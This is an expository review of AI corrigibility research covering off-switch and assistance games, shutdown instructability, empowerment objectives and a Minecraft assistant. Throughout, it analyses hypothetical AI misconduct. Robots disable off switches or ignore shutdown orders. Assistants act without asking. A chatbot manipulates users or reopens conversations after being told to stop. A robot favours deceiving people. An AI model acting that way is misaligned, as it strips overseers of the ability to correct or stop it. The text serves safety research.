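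"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were the best choice. Less rational people eventually gained more from the robot's disobedience, but the gain took longer because their orders were weaker evidence of what they wanted.

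It is worrying for anyone who wants control that an AI obeys less as it learns more. Milli and colleagues see a benefit in this, since the person gets better outcomes than her own orders would have produced. But that assumes the robot's model of her is accurate. When they left features that the person cared about out of the model, the robot disobeyed too much and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. When they added irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Suppose the household robot's model includes the age of a document but not who wrote it. If its owner orders it to keep letters from her late mother, it will treat the order as a mistake.

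Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, and suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it also works out which weights on its features would best explain that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check, so one that often fails should keep obeying.

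Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a fault that this test would miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) Suppose a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it means to do either. Its owner keeps ordering the good action. Her orders match the robot's predictions, so it passes the test with a perfect score, but it goes on performing the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

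Carey's wider objection is that the theorems assume there are no errors in the robot's prior (the probabilities it starts with) or its reward formula. People want an off switch because they may have made such errors. In Carey's games, the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward formula. In half of those cases it takes an action worth -50 to the person, and no outcome is worth more than 2 to her. That 5% risk lowers the game's average value to her by 2.5, which makes it negative whatever orders she gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the switch. When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey the switch, the game's value rose to 0.9, but it became negative again if the robot could avoid situations in which the switch worked.

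An error in the prior has the same effect on the pile of papers. Suppose the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish and thinks its owner errs 1% of the time. It values shredding at 4 and waiting at 3.96, so it shreds them, even if her passport is in the pile. If it saw her run for the switch, it would conclude that she was making one of her mistakes, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

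Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add a subtler way for a robot to misread its owner. Their robot learns her preferences from a record of her choices. Suppose she repeatedly has to choose between keeping her mother's letters and having a clear table, and she cannot compare the two. She will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. A robot that assumes she always has a definite preference will treat the reversals as errors, which raises its estimate of e and weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues also criticise Wängberg and colleagues for representing a person's mistakes as attempts to make things as bad as possible for herself. That account of human error is odd, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic above, because when there are only two options, failing to pick the better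 one means picking the worse.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot whose owner is less than fully rational stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A system that produces a single best guess about her preferences, as standard neural networks do, fails this condition. Benavoli and colleagues also recommend ranking the shutdown instruction above everything else the robot values, so that no benefit from its task can outweigh it. Carey similarly calls for a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that overrides the rest of the system even when the rest is badly wrong. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a system could be described as an assistance game, but does not construct one. Neither safeguard depends on the robot having a model of its owner.

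### After the robot has learned enough

Another objection is the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because its owner knows something about her preferences that it doesn't. Everything it learns about her narrows that gap. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new when she presses the off switch, and it no longer has a reason to defer.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts the objection that MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, makes to the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that people have programmed to pursue their preferences instead of its own. The AI announces that it will cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and it is unsure only about the colour. An AI like this has a reason to ask people about colours but no reason to stop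 when they object to the paperclips.

The robot can have reason to stop deferring long before it has learned what its owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, spend a week reading her correspondence, and then decide about the papers. If the reading settled the question without reducing the payoff, this plan would be worth 2.8. Waiting for an owner who errs 5% of the time is worth 2.57. The robot therefore disables the switch before reading anything, because it expects the correspondence to show what she wants.

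Giving the robot a doubt that no evidence could settle would not help either, because it would average over the possibilities. If it thought there was a 0.7 chance that the papers were rubbish, and nothing its owner did could change that, shredding them would have an expected value of 1.0, and the robot would go ahead.

Defenders of assistance games can answer that the robot in this example is right, because it has learned what its owner wants and protects her papers more reliably than she would. They can add that if it had learned the wrong thing, the fault would lie in its prior, which might have given no probability to her true preferences, and that a bad enough programming error can defeat any design. This answer addresses the case where the learning goes well, but the critics wanted a robot that people could correct when the learning had gone badly, and a robot that keeps deferring only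 if its prior was right doesn't meet that requirement.

How much this matters depends partly on timing. While a robot still has much to learn about its owner, and she is the best source, its uncertainty gives it an incentive to consult her. Assistance games could therefore be useful for a long time without protecting against their designers' mistakes.

### When each side knows something the other does not

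In the original game, the owner knows everything that matters. But an advanced AI would often know things she doesn't, such as the contents of a program it has just read. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed that this can give the AI a reason to bypass the owner, even if she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the AI wants.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Running the code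 has these payoffs:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is a crashed computer, while the −1 is code that fails harmlessly. Suppose the assistant always asks. The user doesn't know which code the assistant has, so she says no on version 1.0, where the average payoff of running it is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The four cases are equally likely, so always asking is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

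The assistant does best to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. Legacy code contributes (3 − 1)/4 and modern code contributes 5/4, because the user stops it on version 1.0, for a total of 7/4. The assistant gains by acting alone on legacy code because it knows that the code can at worst fail harmlessly, whereas the user would refuse to run it on version 1.0 for fear of a crash.

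To find this policy, the assistant must realise that the user knows her own version but not the type of code, and predict that she would therefore refuse legacy code on the one system where it works. In the original game it was enough for the assistant to believe that she acts on her preferences, but now it also needs a model of her beliefs. If she knows its policy, she can in turn infer from being asked that the code is modern. Carey and Everitt avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent knows what the person has observed, which is one condition in their proof that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should.

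Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always safely defer to a user who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows, including her preferences. Telling people more or letting the AI know less does not reliably keep the AI deferential, even though the proof seems to suggest that it would.

A second version of the game shows why. There are now three equally likely systems, and two equally likely types of code that only the assistant can tell apart:

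| User's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of her version number. The assistant then does best by always asking. She says yes on version 2.0 and no otherwise, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, she can tell version 1.1 from version 1.0, so she can approve type B code on 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0, provided she knows she is being asked about type B. The assistant ensures that she knows by asking only about type B and running type A without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it asked about everything. Giving the user more information has made the assistant defer to her less, and it now runs type A code on version 1.1, where the payoff is −2.

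Letting the assistant and the user communicate doesn't necessarily restore deference. If the assistant could report everything it had observed, the user could make every decision, and the first game would be worth 2. But Garber and colleagues constructed cases with a limited set of messages in which adding one message to the set changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. They also considered a user who infers nothing from being asked. Giving this user more information can lower the payoff for both of them, so an assistant that models her correctly may have a reason to keep her less informed.

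Garber and colleagues argue that even policies that are by definition best for the user can be objectionable, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about, and an AI that bypasses her to maximise them could be acting against her wishes. They leave open how often situations like these arise outside constructed examples. Their model also assumes that asking doesn't lower the payoff. In the example of the papers, a robot that was 70% confident would stop asking if interrupting its owner lowered the payoff by more than 1.8, and one that was 99% confident would stop if it lowered the payoff by more than 0.06.

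### Asking without inferring preferences

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) add a penalty for asking and drop the attempt to learn what the person wants. They leave a trained AI agent unchanged and add a layer that chooses at each step between "play", which carries out the agent's next action, and "ask". At the same moment, the overseer chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and she oversees.

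Their central theorem is that when the layer changes from asking to playing in some situation, the change can't harm the overseer if it benefits the AI. The theorem requires a game in which one shared quantity tracks what either player gains by changing its own policy, and in which the overseer doesn't benefit simply from being asked more often. The easiest way to meet both requirements is to give the two players the same reward, but then the theorem adds very little, since anything that benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one each time the AI asks or the overseer oversees.

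In the first test, an agent learned an efficient route to a goal on a grid, and lava was then placed across the route. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, so she replaced a dangerous step with a random safe one. Unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end each side intervened on 28.2% of steps, down from about half.

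The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services, and the user's instructions leave out something important. In one, the assistant has to give guests access to a smart lock without being sure who they are or how long they are staying. Overman and Bayati trained one language model to choose between playing and asking, and another to act as the overseer. On scenarios held back from training, the first model asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The second oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

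The asking model has to predict very little about its overseer. It needs to recognise a risky step and to have learned that asking tends to bring help. For a single step in the lava grid, asking before an unsafe move is worthwhile if the overseer has more than a 0.1/50, or one in 500, chance of intervening. The model can learn this by trial and error, without a theory of what the overseer wants or knows.

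This simplification has drawbacks. The overseer in the second test was a language model trained alongside the AI on the same reward, and a person may not match it as well. A human overseer also cannot override the AI when it chooses to play rather than ask, so her control depends on the AI having learned when to ask. The designers still have to know what people want, because they decide which actions count as unsafe. If their reward never penalised shredding personal papers, training would give the robot no reason to ask before switching on the shredder.

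## A chatbot that must keep its user able to stop it

An indifferent robot has no reason to tell its owner about a gas leak, and a robot in an assistance game may overrule her once it is confident in its estimate of what she wants. Carey and Everitt define a form of control that rules out both failures. Their running example is a highly capable future chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time a person spends talking to it.

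Some users are glad to have the conversation, and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can interfere with a user's control by shaping the conversation so that she never asks it to stop, for instance by ending every message with a question she would feel rude to ignore. If she does ask, it can still interfere by opening a new window and continuing the conversation there.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

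Obedience, as before, means that a request to stop (H = 0) always works, including on any agents the chatbot has created. The definitions of vigilance and caution also refer to what is good for the user. Let U be how well things turn out for her, with 0 as neutral, and let U₀ be how well they would turn out if the chatbot stopped. Let o be what she has observed by the time she decides whether to ask the chatbot to stop.

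Vigilance is a property of the user. She is vigilant if she asks the chatbot to stop whenever, given what she has observed, letting it continue is worse for her on average than stopping it:

if E[U | o] < E[U₀ | o], then H = 0.

She may also ask when she doesn't need to. The chatbot's policy has to ensure that she is vigilant with probability 1.

Caution means that stopping the chatbot would not leave her below neutral on average:

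E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt call a policy with all three properties shutdown instructable. Requiring caution closes a loophole. Suppose the chatbot has persuaded the user to store all her passwords in it. Talking to it is now worth −2 to her, but stopping it would lose the passwords, which would be worth −5. A vigilant user has no reason to stop it, and it can be perfectly obedient because she never asks it to stop. But it is not cautious, because stopping it would leave her at −5.

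### Doing the opposite of what she says

Suppose talking to the chatbot is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and stopping is worth 0. Carey and Everitt compare two policies. One leaves the user's judgement alone and does what she asks. The other manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she would otherwise have asked for, then does the opposite of what she asks.

| What would be good for her | Respect and obey | Manipulate and invert |
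|---|---|---|
| Going on talking | She lets it continue, and it does | She asks it to stop, and it continues |
| Stopping | She asks it to stop, and it does | She lets it continue, and it stops |

Both policies continue for exactly the users who benefit, so both are worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The inverting policy is contrived, because a chatbot that maximised only conversation time would manipulate the user and then keep talking. But it shows that a policy can produce good outcomes without leaving the user in control. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if it stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone has asked it to, and the inverting policy meets this definition.

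The difference appears if the user's values change so that she cares only about the chatbot doing as she says. The inverting policy is then worth −1 to her, while switching the chatbot off is worth 0.

Manipulation also requires an accurate model of the person. In another of their examples, an overseer prefers one of three actions, and manipulating her may or may not shift her answer from that action to the next one. An agent that manipulates her and corrects for the shift earns more than 2/3 if it predicted her reaction correctly and −2/3 if it didn't. An agent that leaves her alone and follows her answer earns 2/3 whether or not manipulation would have shifted her answer, so it doesn't need to predict anything about her.

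### Why the user benefits

The proof that a shutdown instructable policy benefits the user divides her possible situations into two groups. Where continuing looks worse than stopping, vigilance guarantees that she asks the chatbot to stop and obedience guarantees that it does, so she gets the value of stopping. In all other situations, the policy gives her at least that value on average. Overall, she does at least as well as if the chatbot had always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping has a value of at least 0.

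Obedience alone is not enough, because a chatbot can talk its user out of asking it to stop. Suppose bad conversations are worth −4 instead of −1, and the chatbot talks the user out of 40% of the requests she would otherwise have made. Its value to her is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = −0.3, even though it obeys every request she makes. Carey and Everitt construct a similar case in which the indifference methods produce an agent that manipulates its overseer, obeys her and is worth −1/4 to her.

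Another theorem concerns non-obstruction, which Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 as the underlying reason to want corrigible AI. A policy is non-obstructive over a range of changes to what the user wants if, after each change, when she acts on her new goals, she does at least as well with the AI running as she would with it switched off.

Carey and Everitt proved that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive over every change in the user that preserves her vigilance. A change of mind does not affect obedience, which is defined by how the chatbot responds to a request, whatever led her to make it. If she also remains vigilant, the argument about the two groups of situations applies again. For the converse, suppose that in some situation the chatbot would disobey, or the user would fail to ask it to stop when she should. However rare that situation is,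 one can imagine a user for whom continuing in it is bad enough to outweigh all the good the chatbot does elsewhere, so the policy would obstruct her.

Non-obstruction doesn't require caution. The chatbot that holds the user's passwords could satisfy it, because she is still better off with the chatbot running than without it.

### What the chatbot has to predict

To be obedient, the chatbot has to make sure that a request to stop shuts it down. For this it needs to know about windows, processes and any agents it has started, but it doesn't need to predict the user. It does need to predict her to ensure vigilance, because whether she asks it to stop when she should depends on how she responds to what it does. If it tells her at one in the morning that they have been talking for three hours, one user will say goodnight and another will feel flattered, so the message leaves only the first vigilant.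 Carey and Everitt therefore treat shutdown instructability as a joint property of an agent and a particular person.

The chatbot may also need to predict what its user believes. The average in the definition of vigilance depends on the chatbot's actual policy, so she can't be vigilant just by trusting its account of itself. Suppose half of the conversations that seem pleasant are worth 1 and the other half are worth −4 because they hide a harm. The average is then −1.5, so a vigilant user who couldn't tell them apart would have to end them all. If the chatbot told her which ones were harmful, she could continue the rest. To tell her efficiently, the chatbot has to know what she has already noticed.

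The one way to get vigilance without any model of the user is for her to ask the chatbot to stop every time, but then she would control a chatbot she never used.

An AI that ensures its overseer is vigilant can still manipulate people in some ways. It might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant overseer would let it continue because the net effect was positive. It could also manipulate her into being vigilant, for example by frightening her. The definition covers her decision about whether to stop the AI, and protects her other decisions only if interfering with them would make her better off stopping it.

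### Defining vigilance without knowing her values

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the AI's usual reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. The algorithm is sound if some policy meets all three conditions, but designers can't apply it directly because vigilance and caution both refer to U, the user's true values. Designers who could write U down could have the AI maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. Corrections are also meant to protect people from mistakes in the values that designers give an AI, so a method that starts from the correct values assumes this problem is already solved.

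Carey and Everitt list several partial substitutes. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the user, or designers could train the AI to spell out the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods could remove its incentive to lie, and tools for inspecting its internal workings could detect lies. To make the AI cautious, designers could penalise effects that are large or hard to reverse, which requires a causal model of the world but not a precise account of what the user values. None of these establishes that she will be vigilant with probability 1. They could still help a great deal if occasional lapses are tolerable, but Carey and Everitt leave the question of how close to 1 is enough for future work.

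Even for an obedient AI, what counts as shutting down depends on the AI's job. For a chatbot, closing the program may be enough, but an AI that runs an electricity network would have to hand over control before it stopped.

### Leaving vigilance to the designer

The user benefits just as much if something other than the chatbot keeps her vigilant. A company could put a clock in the chat window, have a separate program summarise the last hour in plain words, or end every session after half an hour unless she renewed it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, suggests periodic check-ins with users. It also warns that training for short-term satisfaction may inadvertently favour behaviour that undermines people's power in the long run.

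With such measures, the AI may not need to model the user. A timer that ends every session needs no model of anyone, though it also cuts off people who were right to continue. If the user can renew the session, the designer has to predict when people will click "continue" out of habit. The company can test different notices on thousands of users and keep the one that leaves the fewest people regretting that they stayed. But this shows only how users respond on average. If a notice works for 95% of them, the chatbot may be the only one with enough evidence to tell that a particular user is in the other 5%.

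More seriously, the chatbot may work against the measure. If it has learned what keeps the user talking, it can turn the notice into a joke, or save its most interesting remark for the minute before she has to renew. The designer's safeguards are therefore most reliable when the chatbot is too weak to anticipate how she will react to them, or has no reason to change her reaction.

### Predicting what the overseer would prefer

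In an essay also called *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) bases control entirely on predicting the overseer. His corrigible AI acts on her short-term preferences, including those about how it should treat her. It therefore helps her find and correct its mistakes, keeps her informed and leaves her in control of resources. When she presses the off switch, it turns off because she prefers that it do so. It needs no compensating reward, and the press doesn't have to provide new evidence about her long-term goals.

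In one version, the AI predicts the user's answer to the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" Before ending a message with a question meant to keep her online, the chatbot would predict her reaction to that tactic. Christiano argues that a rough model is good enough for this. An AI can predict that someone wants a robot to turn off when she presses the switch, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her, without a precise account of her values. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to devise a good deception, so an AI that can devise one should be able to tell when a plan is misleading. As AI systems improve, they should fail at such predictions less often.

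Small errors should then correct themselves. An AI that knows her preferences only approximately can still predict that she would want it to know them better, and would build successors that serve them better. Christiano describes a broad basin of attraction, meaning that designers need to get close enough to corrigibility for the system to move further towards it. He contrasts this with an AI that tries to pursue her long-term values, which could become her adversary if it were slightly wrong about them.

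This replaces U with something designers can check, since they can ask her how happy she is. But her answer can depend on when they ask. At one in the morning she may sincerely prefer to keep talking, and if the chatbot has spent three hours encouraging that preference, her approval is poor evidence that she is in control. The argument works better if the AI predicts her reaction to the whole plan before carrying it out.

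Christiano acknowledges that his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training, and he sets aside whether the predictor is reliable elsewhere. He thinks the most plausible remedy is training on deliberately difficult cases. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that seems corrigible while it is weaker than people could behave in extreme and unforeseen ways once it is more intelligent. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle that it reconsiders. He concedes that learning to be corrigible doesn't protect an AI against failures of its own learning.

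### Recognising the overseer as an agent

A more demanding account defines corrigibility by the AI's relationship to its principal, the person whose corrections it should accept. The AI aims to give her the power to fix flaws in its construction, thinking and actions. It must therefore distinguish agents from everything else and identify her among them. On this account, she has power when what she wants affects what happens through her actions. To represent that, the AI must represent her as someone who has values, acts on them and might have wanted something different.

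The user must also be able to fix flaws freely, which depends on her judgement. As an analogy, suppose a person walks around a grid and may plant a flag on any square. A robot that stands still is just a fixed obstacle. If it moves around for its own purposes, any square it enters could be in her way, so it has to guess where she is going to stay out of her path. In a conversation, silence is the equivalent of standing still, but a chatbot has to speak. It could answer a question about its faults with several true and reassuring facts that distract her from the one that matters. To avoid this, it has to work out what she is trying to think about, which requires theory of mind.

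A corrigible AI of this kind would repair its off switch if it broke and volunteer bad news about itself. But the definition is in ordinary language and doesn't specify what counts as a flaw or how much influence over someone's thinking is too much.

### Measuring how much a person can affect

Power has mathematical counterparts. One is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the most information an agent's actions can carry about later states of the world. A person in a hall with four unlocked doors can reach four different rooms, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the doors are locked, every action leaves her in the hall and her empowerment is 0.

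An assistant that maximises this quantity unlocks doors without asking where she wants to go. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, approximated it by simulating a person who acts at random and measuring how widely the outcomes vary. A model of someone acting at random is about as crude as a model of a person can be. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used her actual behaviour instead. Their assistant learns to predict later states in two ways, with and without knowing her current action. Its reward, averaged over what happens, is

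log [ P(later state | current state, her action) / P(later state | current state) ],

with the assistant's own action taken into account in both predictions. The reward is high when knowing what she just did makes the future much easier to predict. The assistant has to observe her actions and learn what tends to follow them, which includes what she does next, but it doesn't estimate her goals.

Myers and colleagues tested this in a grid where a simulated person tries to reach a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of her way. With two blocks, their method and the older one did about equally well. With more blocks, their method did better, and the older one did worse than an assistant acting at random. They also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, again with a simulated person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 when the assistant used their method, 69 when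 it acted at random and 39 when it inferred the person's reward. Their method also scored highest in the other two kitchens.

Myers and colleagues prove that greater empowerment helps people get what they want, but the proof assumes that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. Pursuing real goals often narrows a person's options. The researchers give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to stop the family from having the child.

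Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. They had a language model estimate how likely each stretch of a simulated programmer's code was, given what came before. They then trained the assistant to supply the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold, then stop. The assistant fills in the predictable parts and leaves the next real choice to the programmer.

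In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an ordinary model limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the ordinary model's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from the assistant. The assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary model, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. All the problems were competitive programming exercises.

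Here the assistant uses its predictions of the user's choices to decide when to leave her alone. The method treats a choice as important when it is hard to predict, which is reasonable for writing code but less so for keeping the user in control of the assistant. A programmer's choice of variable name rarely matters, though it is hard to predict. Her decision to end the session at six does matter, even if she always stops then and the assistant can easily predict it.

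### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that empowers its user can take power from somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her actions affected the future less than they would have with an assistant acting at random. This happened in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

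Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of grids, and the one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first treated the bystander's movements as noise to suppress. The second assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for her movements and had less reason to freeze her. If this explanation is right, even a very poor model of another person can make an assistant less harmful to her.

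In a further test, the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. Serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 grids. The new objective increased her empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. The user scored lower as a result.

### A robot that protects her power from her

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals a person could achieve. If C(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she had it, her power in bits is

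log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where the sum runs over every goal she might have. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, it is log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0. The robot then combines everyone's power over time, giving extra weight to those who have least.

The robot must predict what its user would do for each goal she might have, but it never guesses which goal she actually has. Its model of her includes how often she makes mistakes, her habits, the social norms she follows, and what she expects other people to do. Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

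How the robot models its user's mistakes affects how it takes orders. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a robot that can ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. If the user errs 10% of the time and a goal loses 1% of its value to her with each step of delay, the robot does best to ask once and then obey. More questions would catch more mistakes, but they would also delay her and give her more chances to refuse by accident.

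The results for off switches are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The robot's help gives the user more power than she would have alone. She would lose that extra power permanently if she destroyed the robot, so for most settings of the model it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless its help is too useful to her or it expects her to press either button too often.

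The same objective can favour deception. If people would achieve more by being wrong about how others will behave, the robot may encourage the mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the gap between people's beliefs and the robot's predictions, but they are not sure that this deception is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's total power. By Carey and Everitt's definition, a robot that disables the destroy button is disobedient. The probability that the owner would press the switch didn't affect the utility-indifferent robot's choice, but here it helps determine whether she has a working pause button.

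## A Minecraft assistant that predicts its user's next action

So far, the designers have mostly supplied their own predictions about people, by choosing an error rate or a list of possible goals. An assistant for a realistic task needs a predictor based on what people actually do. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one for an assistance game set in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks.

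### The building game

The user sees the plan of a house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant sees the blocks and everything the user does, but not the plan. Both can move, place blocks and break them in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, with ten types of block (counting air). This allows more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The pair gains 1 point for each action that brings the structure closer to the plan and loses 1 point for each that takes it further away.

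There are more than 10^400 possible plans. Earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals, so a machine could keep a separate probability for each. That is impossible here, but the plans are all houses, and a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest of a house. Some help requires very little knowledge of the plan. For example, once the user has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig out the inside.

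### Why trial and error fails

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, with a simulated user that had the plan. Working alone, this user completed 71% of a house and placed or broke blocks 200 times. With the PPO assistant, the user placed or broke blocks 203 times, and the assistant contributed nothing.

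The points are a very noisy signal. Many of them depend on what the user does, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. Even a good guess often loses a point. If the assistant is 60% sure that a block belongs in an empty position, placing it gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, but still loses a point four times in ten. An untrained assistant guesses far worse, so it soon learns that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, and it stops building before it has learned to guess well.

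Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions made the signal clearer. Its share of the house rose to 3.5%, and to 7.2% with an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the user from acting. Under the shared reward, a house of 100 blocks is worth 100 points no matter who places them. If the assistant scores only for its own blocks and the user places 70, it gets 30 points, plus one for each block it can place before she does. It could then raise its score by walling her into a corner. An assistant that builds 7% of a house is unlikely to discover this strategy, but a more capable one might.

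### Four outputs and a search

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of the game. AlphaZero can do this because the rules determine what each move leads to and who has won. The building assistant doesn't know what the user will do next or which blocks are correct, so it has to predict both. Its neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

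- **Action:** how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks.
- **Value:** how many points the pair can expect from here on.
- **Goal:** the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house.
- **Next human action:** the probability of each action the user might take next.

The search uses these outputs to try out actions in simulation. It picks a promising action for the assistant, draws an action for the user from the fourth output, and works out which blocks would then be in place. It scores the result using the goal output. If that output gives a probability of 0.7 to stone at an empty position and 0.3 to the position staying empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. In general, the estimated reward is

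Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × p(θ | h′),

where the sum runs over every possible plan θ, R is the number of points, s is the current state of the game, and a_H and a_R are the actions of the user and the assistant. The last term is the probability of the plan given h′, the history including the simulated actions. The search continues from the new situation until it reaches one it hasn't tried before, where the value output supplies an estimate of the remaining points. In training, the assistant ran 100 of these simulations before each action and favoured the actions that the search had tried most often.

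Because h′ includes the user's simulated action, the search can account for what the assistant is about to learn. For example, if the user is likely to start on the roof soon, her first few blocks will show its shape, so the assistant may do better to dig foundations until then.

After each batch of practice games, training adjusts the action output towards the choices the search made and the value output towards the points the pair later collected. It adjusts the other two outputs towards the true plan and the user's actual moves. With the resulting assistant, the simulated user needed 158 actions instead of 200. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the pair completed 80% of it.

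The trained assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and used only the action output. Training had relied on predicting the user's next action, but the assistant could then act without using that prediction. It still needed to remember what the user had done, since a version with no memory of earlier moves contributed nothing to the house.

### Eight simulated users

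The fourth output predicts the user's next action without access to her plan. Training also requires a human model that is given the plan and simulates the user. If that model behaves unlike real people, the assistant will learn to help the simulated user rather than real ones. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models.

Two of the models were reward maximisers, which learned to build houses efficiently without data from people. Three were imitators, which learned from recorded games to predict what a person would do in each situation. One learned from games in which people built alone, another from games in which they had a helper, and the third from both. Each of the last three models combined one of the imitators with a search for actions that earn points, weighted towards actions to which the imitator gave a high probability.

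There were recordings of only 18 games by five people. In half of them, an experienced player who couldn't see the plan acted as the helper. To get more out of so little data, the researchers swapped block types at random, so a game about a stone house could also serve as one about a wooden house.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured each model's accuracy by its cross entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. A model that gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 to a person's next two actions would have a cross entropy of (0.69 + 3.91)/2 = 2.3, the same as if it had given each action 0.1. They also let each model build houses alone and compared its speed with people's.

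| Human model | Cross entropy, people alone | Cross entropy, people with a helper | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitator, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
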